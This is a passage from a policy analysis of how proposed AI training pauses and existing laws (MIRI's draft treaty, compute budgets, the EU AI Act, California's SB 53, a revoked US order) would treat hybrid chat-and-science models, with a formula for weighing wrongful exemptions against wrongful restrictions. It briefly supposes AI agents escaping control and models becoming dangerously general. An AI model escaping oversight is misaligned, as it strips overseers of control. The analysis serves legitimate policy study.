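Calpha is the most conversational of the small projects and would be entirely unrestricted. ESM3 and Evo 2 can't hold a conversation, but they exceed the highest limit. ESM3, a protein model released by EvolutionaryScale in 2024, learnt from protein sequences, structures and keywords for what proteins do. EvolutionaryScale reports that training the 98-billion-parameter version took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, learnt from DNA. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single DNA base, which gives 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰)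 × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Blocking a successor to either model would be a wrongful restriction under the draft's aims, because neither model looks like a step towards superintelligence. They may raise concerns about biological misuse, but this agreement is not designed to address those. The European Union's guidance would separate them from chat models more easily because it is based on language output as well as compute. Under the MIRI draft, their developers could proceed only if the technical body made an exception and neither Washington nor Beijing objected.

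### An earlier version and the changes since

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Its website has another version of the agreement, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with the same compute limits and the same presumption about unauthorised runs. The procedures are quite different:

| | Book's website | MIRI's November 2025 draft |
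|---|---|---|
| Approving a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | An international agency reviews it, and 30 days' silence counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Granting a carve-out | Two-thirds vote of a 15-member council | Decision of the technical body, with an American and a Chinese veto |
| Research on scientific applications | No express permission | Permitted if it does not advance general abilities |

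Under *Article IV* of the website version, a laboratory would benefit if the agency were slow or short of staff. This protection is limited, because the agency can extend the 30-day period as often as it likes by giving notice, and the laboratory's government can only appeal against excessive delay. Still, an official would have to act to keep the laboratory waiting, whereas under the November draft a project could not go ahead while its application sat unread.

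The carve-out rules are harder to rank. In the website version, the council consists of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten elected countries. An exception would need ten of the fifteen votes, and no country would have a veto. The November draft doesn't require ten votes, but China alone could block an exception for an American laboratory, and the United States alone could block one for a Chinese laboratory. Oddly, the website version lets the council change the compute limits by a simple majority, so it would be easier to raise the limit for everybody than to exempt one medical model.

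The website version is stricter on research. It restricts any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that would raise their capabilities or make AI development, deployment or use more efficient. A better way to train a chat model on chemistry might well count as such an improvement. By November, MIRI's team had added the permission for scientific applications, narrowed the restrictions, and tightened the approval of training runs.

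MIRI's May 2026 summary keeps the same three thresholds and the approval by both countries' inspectors, and again lists scientific discovery among the permitted applications.

### Budgets for AI companies

The more recent proposals for the United States mostly divide up a company's compute instead of licensing each run. This changes the consequences of how a hybrid is classified.

Lifland and colleagues wrote their options for companies at the frontier, so the options probably don't cover a university or biotechnology firm training its own model. They propose no exemption for scientific training. They would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from their limit on using new models for AI research, but would allow no exceptions if these proved too complicated or too easy to exploit. The same objection would presumably apply to a scientific exception.

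In November, Dean and Larsen (2026) described in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* how such a budget might work. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort its research into work that improves AI capabilities and work that doesn't, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to verify. Dean and Larsen define capabilities work broadly, as anything with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Only research with minimal effects on capabilities goes into the other category.

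A hybrid whose effects were uncertain would therefore probably count as capabilities work. This resembles a restrict-first default, except that the company could still train the model with part of its allowance. In the AI Futures Project blog post introducing the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimated that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

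A company under this cap with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at their full rated speed, could complete the laboratory's first run of 5 × 10²² FLOP in about eight and a half minutes. The run would take roughly one ten-thousandth of the compute the company could use for capabilities in a year. Misclassifying it would therefore hardly matter to the company or to the pace of AI, whereas under a licensing system the same mistake could end the project.

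Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, come closest to stating a default for doubtful cases. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than overlook something that speeds up AI. But their definition excludes what they call narrow product development, which might include a tool that only designs enzymes. A chat model that also designs enzymes would be harder to fit into that category, and they suggest dropping the exclusion if people find it difficult to apply. They also treat work that uses little compute as negligible, which at a large company would cover most of the hybrid runs described so far.

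By contrast, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed in August 2026 to first identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would move its resources to other work, such as developing new AI applications. A scientific model might therefore gain compute from a slowdown. The proposal's presumption favours any activity not listed as risky, so a hybrid's developer would mainly need to show that it wasn't using a listed kind of automated AI research.

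### Limits based on capability

The main stopping point in the AI Futures Project's Plan A is a level of ability. In notes to a podcast episode about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox put the pause in the mid-2030s, when AI outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything. Before then, countries would limit growth by capping compute and trading the allowances. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, chip makers would sell only to licensed customers, and auditors would check that they did.

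A protein model would be far below that level of ability, and so would most hybrids, at least if they started from today's public models. Their developers would still need chips and a share of the capped compute. They might also have to publish their methods, because the AI Futures Project wants all AI research to be public, so a drug company that trained a chat model on its own molecules would care a great deal whether the work counted as AI research or chemistry.

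Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which the Dutch nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed in 2024, signatories would also halt potentially unsafe training only once AI came too close to escaping human control. Until then, developers could train a hybrid as freely as any other model. After that, a hybrid's developer would need to know whether the authorities considered its training potentially unsafe, which is much the same question as whether the finished model would be general.

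PauseAI, an international campaign group, wants governments to allow the training of powerful general AI only when its safety can be guaranteed. Its proposal excludes narrow systems, such as those for diagnosing illness. AlphaFold 3 would clearly be exempt. A large chat model with extra training on medical scans would be both a general system and a diagnostic one, and its developer could not claim an exemption for the medical use alone.

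## What do existing AI laws infer from language output and scientific purpose?

Laws in the European Union and California separate general AI models from narrow ones, as did a US presidential order that was in force until January 2025. Anyone drafting an exemption for science could borrow their wording. None of the three bans training. They require developers to keep records, assess risks or report to the authorities, so a developer whose model is wrongly treated as general has extra paperwork but can continue the project. They are useful examples of how to draft a presumption, but poor evidence of how a ban would work.

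### Europe's test for a general model

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition doesn't specify how much generality is significant. In July 2025 the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, published a more practical test in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Under this test, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

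The Commission chose language because models that generate it "are typically more capable of competently performing a wider range of tasks", as quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains more fully that people use language to reason, record knowledge and communicate, so a model that handles it well can probably do many things. This inference is good for SciReasoner, Intern-S1-Pro and Calpha, which all began as general models, but it would be weaker for a model that had learnt only enough English to describe proteins.

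The test has exceptions for models that lack real generality. A speech transcriber may take more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can write almost any sentence, but it only writes down what someone has said. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) also lists models for sharpening images, forecasting the weather and gaming as exceptions. The nearest scientific equivalent would be a model that reads a protein sequence and writes a standard description of it. The laboratory's enzyme model is much less like a transcriber, because a user can ask it about anything.

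A model that fails the test can still count as general-purpose if it is competent at a wide range of tasks. But ESM3 and Evo 2, the protein and DNA models that were too large for the MIRI draft, would probably fall outside the European definition. Although both were trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, a string of amino acids or DNA bases is presumably not language in the Commission's sense.

An earlier draft was stricter. In April 2025, the EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed to presume that a model was general-purpose if it could generate text or images and took more than 10²² FLOP to train. The Commission raised the threshold to 10²³ FLOP after the consultation. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes one of the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters that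 took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. The draft would have presumed that this model was general-purpose, but it falls below the final threshold.

The AI Office admitted that compute was an imperfect proxy for generality, but it thought benchmarks were "still too immature" to classify models reliably. It also wanted developers to be able to check the criterion themselves.

The draft was also more explicit about how a developer could overturn the presumption, including by pointing to the training data. A developer that had used 10²³ FLOP to train a model only on computer code, for example, could argue that the model did nothing but coding. A developer could probably have made a similar argument for a model trained only on SMILES strings and protein sequences. But the AI Office thought a rebuttal was unlikely to succeed for a model trained on a broad range of ordinary text. The enzyme laboratory would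 therefore have had difficulty rebutting the presumption, because its finished model would have learnt mostly from ordinary text.

### When further training makes a new model

The laboratory probably wouldn't need to rebut anything, because the guidelines have a separate rule for people who modify someone else's model. They take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Even then, according to the European Commission, they only have to document their changes and the new training data. (A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and supplies it in the EU under their own name.)

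The laboratory's chat model took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the limit would be a third of that, 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The protein run used 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the chat model's training compute. The laboratory could train on fifty times as much data, about 5 trillion tokens, before it became a provider. The original developer would still have duties for the chat model.

If the laboratory doesn't know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the limit is instead a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²², which the protein run exceeds. A laboratory that starts from a poorly documented model could therefore have to complete paperwork for a run that would otherwise be exempt.

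A third of the original compute is a sensible limit when the aim is to avoid documenting the same model twice, but it would be very permissive in a pause. It would allow this chat model about twenty times as much further training as the MIRI draft's ceiling. The allowance would also grow with the size of the starting model, so the largest models could receive the most further training, which is the opposite of what anyone worried about improvements to those models would want.

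### How a developer contests the presumption

Article 51 of the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act then classifies the model as posing systemic risk, and its provider must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

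The procedure in Article 52 has three steps:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it.
2. With the notice, the developer may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The evidence can include benchmark results and scaling laws, which are formulas for predicting a model's performance from its compute and data.
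3. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments.

The stricter duties apply while the Commission considers the developer's arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the developer. If it rejects them, the duties count from when the model met the threshold. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, which is tolerable when the developer can keep training in the meantime. If a pause used the same procedure but barred training during the review, a long delay could end a project even if the regulator never rejected it.

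A developer can start this process before training ends, and perhaps before it begins, because it must notify once it knows that the model will cross the threshold. At that stage it could offer scaling laws and tests of the starting model, but no benchmark results for the finished model. Scaling laws would probably be least reliable for an unusual mixture of data, such as English and proteins, because developers have fewer earlier runs to fit them to.

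The developer also does not have to show that its model is narrow. A large, entirely general chat model could escape the systemic-risk duties if it turned out to be mediocre. For a pause that aims to stop the most capable models from improving, it may be better to ask how capable a model is than whether it is narrow. Intern-S1-Pro would still have had trouble escaping the duties, because its general scores are high.

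There appears to be no comparable procedure at 10²³ FLOP. Developers decide for themselves whether their models are general-purpose, and the Commission can disagree later, so the presumption has much less force in practice than its wording suggests. A developer convinced that its hybrid is narrow can treat it as narrow without first submitting any evidence. If a pause also left this decision to developers, it would work much like an exempt-first default, even with a written presumption that every hybrid is general.

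Getting this wrong has become riskier because the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mostly to delay the duties for high-risk AI systems and to ban two more practices. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, notes that the changes rolled back nothing already in force. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the amended text keeps the definition of a general-purpose model, the 10²⁵ presumption and the exclusions for research.

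### Models made only for science

A separate provision of the Act, Article 2(6), excludes models built and put to use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that the law should "respect freedom of science" and not undermine research.

Both development and use must meet this condition. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* gives the example of a commercial system that a university uses only for research. The system does not qualify, because its developer did not make it exclusively for that purpose. It is less clear whether a hybrid qualifies if a laboratory builds it on a commercial chat model. The laboratory did its own training purely for science, but most of the finished model's abilities come from a product that another company made for general use.

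Suppose the laboratory uses its model to study enzymes and then sells access to it. If customers can use it for anything, its purpose is no longer solely scientific and the exclusion ends. The laboratory has a better argument if it sells only to research chemists, because Article 2(6) does not mention payment. It would still have to explain why a model that can draft emails and write software has only a scientific purpose. A contract limiting customers to research might help, though the model could still do those other tasks.

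Giving the model away could also subject it to regulation. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that a demonstration on a research group's website may count as an AI system under the Act.

Companies that use a hybrid only internally face a similar uncertainty. Pistillo (2025) concludes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Act arguably covers internally used models, unless the company developed and deployed them solely for scientific research. But a drug company might use one hybrid both to study proteins and to develop a medicine for sale. Stakeholders have asked the Commission to clarify how the research exclusions apply to pre-clinical research and product development, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The Commission appears not to have published final guidance yet.

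The AI Act can handle the change of purpose because most of its duties concern supplying a model. Article 2(8) separately excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, whether the developer is building an enzyme designer or an ordinary chat model. Once the laboratory starts selling, it has to comply. A pause would regulate the training itself, which would be over by the time the laboratory changed its mind, so a regulator could forbid the sale but not undo the training.

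Copying the phrase "scientific research and development" into a pause raises a larger problem, because building more capable AI is arguably scientific research too. The exemption would need to exclude AI research, or it might permit the work the pause was meant to stop.

### Biological data and general design in American law

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers to report a model to the federal government if training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained primarily on biological sequences. CSET observed in *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* that this gave biological models more oversight than more general systems. The order was partly about the risk of biological weapons, which a specialised DNA model could raise at a size where a chat model would not. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

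Under this order, adding English to a biological model could have made the rules looser. If "primarily" meant more than half, a developer could have raised its reporting threshold a thousandfold by mixing in enough ordinary text. A model like SciReasoner might not have needed much more text, since protein, DNA and RNA data made up about 54 per cent of the tokens in its further pretraining. That run, however, was too small to report under either threshold.

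The outcome could also depend on whether the chat model's original training counted. Suppose the enzyme laboratory used 300 billion tokens of protein data, which would take about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. If only the new data counted, the model would be primarily biological and the laboratory would have to report it. If the chat model's 15 trillion tokens were included, only 2 per cent of the data would be biological, so the higher threshold would apply and the model would be far below it.

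California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, defines the models it covers by their generality. A "foundation model" must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The law covers its developer only if training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP (DLA Piper, 2025). Covered developers' duties include publishing transparency reports and reporting serious safety incidents (ZwillGen).

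This definition combines several meanings of "narrow". Its first condition concerns the data, its second the developer's purpose, and its third, roughly, what the model could do after a little more training. A foundation model must meet all three. A developer could therefore argue that a hybrid built for enzymes was not designed for generality, even if users could easily adapt it to other work. The definition does not presume generality from the ability to write, so California would probably have to prove generality in an enforcement case.

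The table compares the laboratory's original plan, with 100 billion tokens of further training, and Evo 2, which has no language part.

| Rule | Laboratory's hybrid | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| EU test at 10²³ FLOP | General-purpose, but the laboratory's changes are too small to make it a provider | Over the threshold, but probably not general-purpose because it doesn't generate language |
| EU presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP | Below the threshold, at about 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Below the threshold, at about 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
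| EU research exclusion | Doubtful, because it is also a chat model | Plausible if its developers made and supplied it only for research |
| Revoked US order | No report, whether or not the original training counts | Report required |
| California's SB 53 | Too small | Too small |

Under the European test, the hybrid counts as the more general model, while the American order would have required a report only for Evo 2. Each result fits the purpose of its law. Drafters of a pause meant to prevent superintelligence have reason to treat language as a warning sign, as the Commission does. The order's lower threshold would suit a pause meant to prevent biological weapons, but drafters of that pause would need to stop developers from avoiding the threshold by adding English to the training data.

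## How should the two possible mistakes be weighed?

A regulator could wrongly restrict the enzyme laboratory's hybrid model, which would lose whatever science it would have produced, or wrongly exempt it, which could defeat the purpose of the pause. The regulator therefore needs to decide how likely the danger must be before refusing an exemption.

### Finding the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the model would be dangerously general. (This is a stricter condition than being general. Calpha is general, but it is weaker than the public model it came from.) Let *L* be the loss from a wrongful exemption and *C* the loss from a wrongful restriction. Permitting the run has an expected loss of *pL*, and refusing it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*. Refusing is better when:

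*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If a wrongful exemption is four times as bad as a wrongful restriction, the regulator should refuse an exemption when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 20 per cent. If it is fifty times as bad, the threshold falls to about 2 per cent. A model with a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous would be exempt in the first case but not in the second.

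Lawyers have a similar problem when they decide how strong the evidence in a trial should be. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, compares it to medicine. A sensible doctor wouldn't operate just because a disease was more likely than not. The doctor would also consider how much the operation would help a sick patient and harm a healthy one. Kaplow applies the same reasoning to licences and finds that the best threshold can be far above or below 50 per cent. In the formula, 50 per cent is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

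He also points out that high stakes don't settle the matter, because they can make both mistakes worse. Only the ratio of *L* to *C* affects the threshold. *L* has to be a net figure because a dangerous hybrid might also design useful enzymes, whose value the regulator should subtract from the harm.

In Kaplow's basic model, the default itself makes no difference. A regulator that restricts AI models with at least a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous could call its rule restrict-first, with an 80 per cent standard for proving safety, or exempt-first, with a 20 per cent standard for showing danger. Its decisions would be the same. By contrast, a fixed standard of 90 per cent treats one mistake as nine times as bad as the other. The worse mistake is a wrongful exemption under a restrict-first default and a wrongful restriction under an exempt-first default.

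### Can anyone predict the danger?

People who would restrict first can argue that nobody can predict a model's abilities before training, that the worst outcome would be irreversible, and that a delayed project can always start later. This is a form of the precautionary principle. Its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that could be serious or irreversible. That version doesn't assign the burden of proof to anyone, whereas the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists signed in 1998, puts it on whoever proposes the activity.

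Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, quotes an even stronger version, which forbids a risky activity until science shows that the damage will not occur. Taken literally, this requires complete certainty, a higher standard than any criminal court applies, and no developer of a hybrid could meet it. A restrict-first default therefore needs something like the Wingspread wording, because the Rio wording is too weak to establish it and the strongest version would turn it into a ban.

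Scher and colleagues want "conservative limits" because they doubt that anyone can foresee dangerous abilities. Good evidence supports part of this doubt. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks on which an earlier team had tested language models of various sizes. Developers hope that scores on such tasks improve smoothly as models get better at predicting text, so that they can extrapolate from small models to large ones. Scores improved smoothly on only 18 of the 46 tasks. On the others, they fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no usable trend.

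The experimental details mattered too. On one test of common sense, scores followed a clean trend in one team's experiments but went up and down in another's. Changing the text used to measure a model's predictions could reverse which training data looked better. This would make a hybrid harder to assess, because the regulator would have to choose whether to measure its predictions on English, proteins or a mixture.

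*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a more encouraging pattern, in which models that predict text equally well tend to have the same abilities, even abilities nobody could have named in advance. If a small trial suggested that a hybrid would be no better at predicting ordinary text than the chat model it started from, that would be some evidence that its general abilities wouldn't improve. But *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can change a model's performance substantially without any change in pretraining compute. The laboratory's run is post-training, so the pattern may be least dependable for the kind of training the regulator has to judge.

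The premise of unpredictability is stronger for particular abilities than for generality. We can expect a chat model to still be able to chat after some training on proteins, even without a scaling law, but it is much harder to know whether the training would add a dangerous ability. Still, unpredictability alone doesn't justify a refusal. It means that *p* is not close to zero or one, so the decision depends on how bad the two mistakes are.

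### How bad is the worst outcome?

*L* is an average over all the dangerous models that regulators might permit by mistake. Most of those would probably do limited harm, and hardly any would cause human extinction. If every wrongly exempted hybrid did, *L* would be enormous, because extinction is irreversible.

Suppose that extinction would kill 8 billion people, and that refusing a safe scientific model costs the equivalent of eight lives on average because medicines arrive later. Extinction is then a billion times as bad as a wrongful restriction, leaving aside future generations. The threshold depends on how likely a wrongly exempted model is to cause it:

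| Chance that a wrongly exempted model causes extinction | *L* | Refuse when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 million | 50*C* | 2 per cent |
| 1 in 250 million | 4*C* | 20 per cent |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.1*C* | 91 per cent |

Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 10 billion can accept the formula, agree that extinction would be a billion times worse, and still let the laboratory train its model unless the model is more than 91 per cent likely to be dangerous. Someone who expects even the most general models to do more good than harm would make *L* negative, and then no value of *p* would justify a refusal. These chances are invented, and it is hard to see what evidence could distinguish 1 in 20 million from 1 in 10 billion. This is a serious weakness of the formula because the two figures lead to opposite policies.

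Scher and colleagues call a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, and note that many experts put the risk at around that level. But that figure covers all future advances in AI. A single training run for a protein model would account for a tiny part of it, especially if the pause had already stopped the largest runs. A supporter of restriction could answer that a wrongful exemption would also damage the pause itself. If one country licensed a run as science and it produced a general model, other countries might stop complying. This is a good reason to make *L* larger than the direct harm from the model, though it doesn't determine how much larger.

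Another approach is to set policy without estimating the chance that a model is dangerous. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, when a new technology creates a catastrophic risk that is real but hard to quantify. He argues that policymakers don't need a precise figure when experts warn of catastrophe. He seems right that uncertainty shouldn't prevent regulation, but maximin is a poor way to distinguish between hybrids. Once a risk counts as real, the rule treats a model with a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous like one with a 90 per cent chance. It also applies only to risks that are more than trivial, and a sceptic would deny that an enzyme model poses such a risk. Tokson was supporting a Californian bill that set basic safety requirements for the most advanced models,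 a much milder measure than a ban on training.

### Can a delayed project make up the loss?

A laboratory that is refused permission keeps its data and can apply again. Kaivanto cites 1974 work by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher on the value of this kind of flexibility when deciding whether to build on wilderness. Because a society can build later but can't restore wilderness it has built on, it is worth waiting if people expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth. A regulator who refuses a hybrid this year could similarly permit it next year, with better tests. But a regulator gains very little by waiting if the tests aren't improving, or if the only way to find out about a model is to train it.

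Meanwhile, people who need a new medicine may die. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes this objection to delaying AI in general. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence succeeds. If *x* is the risk that it kills everyone at once, building it now lengthens the average life when:

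(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the cut-off would be 33 per cent. Bostrom also counts only people who are alive now. He notes that his 2003 work included future generations and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

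A hybrid that designs enzymes offers a much smaller benefit than superintelligence, but delaying it could still cause deaths. If a refusal causes a six-month delay to a medicine that would save 10,000 people a year, 5,000 people die who would have lived, even if permission comes later.

The usual reply is that existing models would stay available. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, people could keep using today's AI, so *C* includes only what the new model would have added. Suppose researchers using existing models would find the medicine only one month later than with the hybrid. The refusal would then lead to about 830 deaths instead of 5,000. This makes *C* smaller but not zero. The reply also gets weaker as a pause goes on, because existing models fall further behind what developers could have built.

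Both mistakes can therefore do permanent harm. Sunstein (2003) described this problem in general terms in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. He called the strong form of the principle "literally paralyzing" because regulating and doing nothing both create risks, so it forbids both. In his view, it seems to offer guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They dislike losses more than they value equivalent gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. In a pause, an escape by AI agents would make the news, but patients would never hear about a medicine that nobody developed. The formula avoids the paralysis by counting both losses, though the same biases could still affect a regulator's estimates.

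Irreversibility can also favour exemption. Easterbrook (1984), in *The Limits of Antitrust*, argued that courts should lean towards tolerating business practices they don't understand. A wrongly permitted monopoly eventually attracts competitors through its high prices, whereas precedent can keep a mistaken ban on a useful practice in place for decades. He concluded that mistaken tolerance is "self-correcting, while erroneous condemnations are not".

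Market forces would not correct the mistake of exempting a dangerous hybrid. Inspectors might, if they could test the finished model in a monitored data centre and have it deleted, but once the developer had published the model's parameters, nobody could recall all the copies. Easterbrook's worry about mistaken bans applies more directly. Regulators who wrongly exempt a model can test it later and discover their mistake, but if they wrongly refuse one, they have nothing to test and may never find out that it would have been safe. A regulator that restricts by default could repeat this mistake for years without seeing any evidence of it.

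### Is freedom of research a reason to exempt?

Supporters of exempting scientific models by default can appeal to scientists' freedom, the known benefits of their work, and the danger of an authority that never grants approval.

As Tokson describes it, *AI Snake Oil* makes a strong version of the argument from freedom, which holds that the state should not restrict people on the basis of controversial beliefs that a reasonable person could reject. Tokson rejects this principle, arguing that it would invalidate a great many existing laws. It would also rule out most training pauses, since reasonable people disagree about whether advanced AI threatens humanity. Someone who holds this principle should oppose the pause itself, and exempting scientific models would remove only part of the objection.

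A milder view, that freedom of research has some value of its own, is easier to defend. On this view, a wrongful restriction does more harm than the loss of medicine alone, so *C* should be larger. Scher and colleagues accept something like this when they call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and try to keep their own restrictions narrow. But if no amount of safety could ever justify limiting research, *C* is infinite and the formula always favors permission. Two sides with opposing commitments this absolute have no trade to offer each other. Kaivanto calls such commitments protected values, and thinks they explain why the strongest forms of precaution and of freedom to innovate are incompatible.

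The argument from known benefits also has a strong version. Kaivanto quotes the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, which argued in 2019 that speculative worries should not hold back AI's concrete benefits. He also quotes the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who would generally permit new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. They have a point for science as a whole, because AlphaFold and similar tools have produced useful results, whereas nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Estimates of *C* therefore rest on better evidence than estimates of *L*.

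The benefits of a particular untrained hybrid are less concrete. If developers can't reliably predict a model's scores on ordinary language tasks, they probably can't promise that it will design good enzymes either. A small chance of a very large loss may also outweigh a likely but modest benefit, and the formula includes both.

The worry that an authority would never approve a model comes from officials' incentives. An official who permits a harmful model will probably be blamed, but few people will notice if an enzyme is never designed because a model was refused. Officials might therefore refuse models at a much lower *p* than the formula recommends. Easterbrook adds that prohibitions create their own supporters, including businesses they protect from competition. A company with an older, permitted protein model might be glad if regulators refused its competitors' models.

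Deadlines and appeals would help. For example, the version of MIRI's agreement on the book's website treats 30 days with no reply from the agency as approval. But a rule like that would let a dangerous model through when the agency was short of staff, so it makes more sense for small runs than for large ones.

Similarly, an exempt-first authority might never restrict a model. Under Thierer's "compelling case" standard, the regulator would need strong evidence, and the developer would hold most of it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues for this reason that the burden of proof should fall on AI developers. It borrows the argument from Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice, who applied it to French nuclear tests in a 1995 dissenting opinion. The argument works well for the training data and the plan, which the enzyme laboratory has and the regulator doesn't. It works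 less well for the finished model's abilities, which neither knows before training. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* also describes a weaker reading of the precautionary principle, under which governments may restrict a technology without full evidence but don't have to.

### When would the two defaults agree?

If proof were free and always accurate, both defaults would permit the safe AI models and block the rest. Their outcomes diverge as tests become less reliable, and Kaivanto's model shows how quickly this can happen.

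Suppose that one hybrid in ten is dangerously general, and that a test gives each model a score, with dangerous models tending to score higher. The regulator should refuse a model when its score is sufficiently more typical of dangerous models than of safe ones:

(chance of this score if dangerous) / (chance of this score if safe) > (0.9 / 0.1) × (*C* / *L*)

When *L* is 4*C*, the right-hand side is 2.25, so the regulator refuses only if the score points towards danger. When *L* is 50*C*, it is 0.18, so the regulator refuses unless the score points strongly towards safety. The table shows the results for three tests, assuming that the scores of safe and dangerous models follow bell curves of the same width. A test's accuracy is how often it scores a random dangerous model above a random safe one, so a test that scored models at random would be 50 per cent accurate.

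| Accuracy of the test | Models refused when *L* = 4*C* | Models refused when *L* = 50*C* | Same decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 per cent | Almost none | Almost all | Almost never |
| 92 per cent | 8 per cent of safe, 72 per cent of dangerous | 44 per cent of safe, 97 per cent of dangerous | 65 per cent of models |
| 99.8 per cent | 1 per cent of safe, 96 per cent of dangerous | 6 per cent of safe, 99 per cent of dangerous | 96 per cent of models |

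With the worst test, both regulators practically ignore the score. One permits nearly everything and the other refuses nearly everything, although they have the same evidence and agree on how common dangerous models are. They rarely disagree when they use the best test, even though one thinks a wrongful exemption is more than twelve times as serious as the other does. Better tests would therefore settle many disputes that arguing about *L* is unlikely to settle.

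People also have to trust the tests. Kaivanto notes that anyone who doesn't trust the science will treat even a good test as worthless and decide by how bad they think each mistake would be. A chemist and a campaigner for a pause who both distrust the test could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a more accurate test wouldn't change either one's mind.

The defaults also differ in who pays for the evidence. Kaplow's finding that the default is immaterial assumes that applying for permission is free. Suppose the evidence costs $1 million to prepare and the laboratory expects an even chance of approval. Under a restrict-first default, the laboratory would gain from applying only if the project were worth more than $2 million to it. Less valuable projects would never reach the regulator, even if they were safe. Under an exempt-first default, the regulator would have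 to pay for the evidence, and a dangerous project could go ahead because the regulator had run out of money to examine it.

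## What would science lose under each default?

Science would lose something under any training pause, whichever default the drafters chose. General models already read papers and plan experiments for scientists, and *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which such a model runs simulations and directs robotic laboratories. A pause would stop companies from training better general models, however the rules treated hybrids. AlphaFold 3 and other plainly narrow models would probably go ahead under either default.

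The default affects only new hybrids whose status is doubtful, so the relevant loss is the science they would produce that nobody could get from existing models.

The losses from the pause and the losses from the default affect each other. Developers usually build hybrids on a general model, so in a long pause even an exempt laboratory would have to start from an ageing one. But a hybrid might also be worth more during a pause, because no better general model would replace it.

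### A cancer prediction

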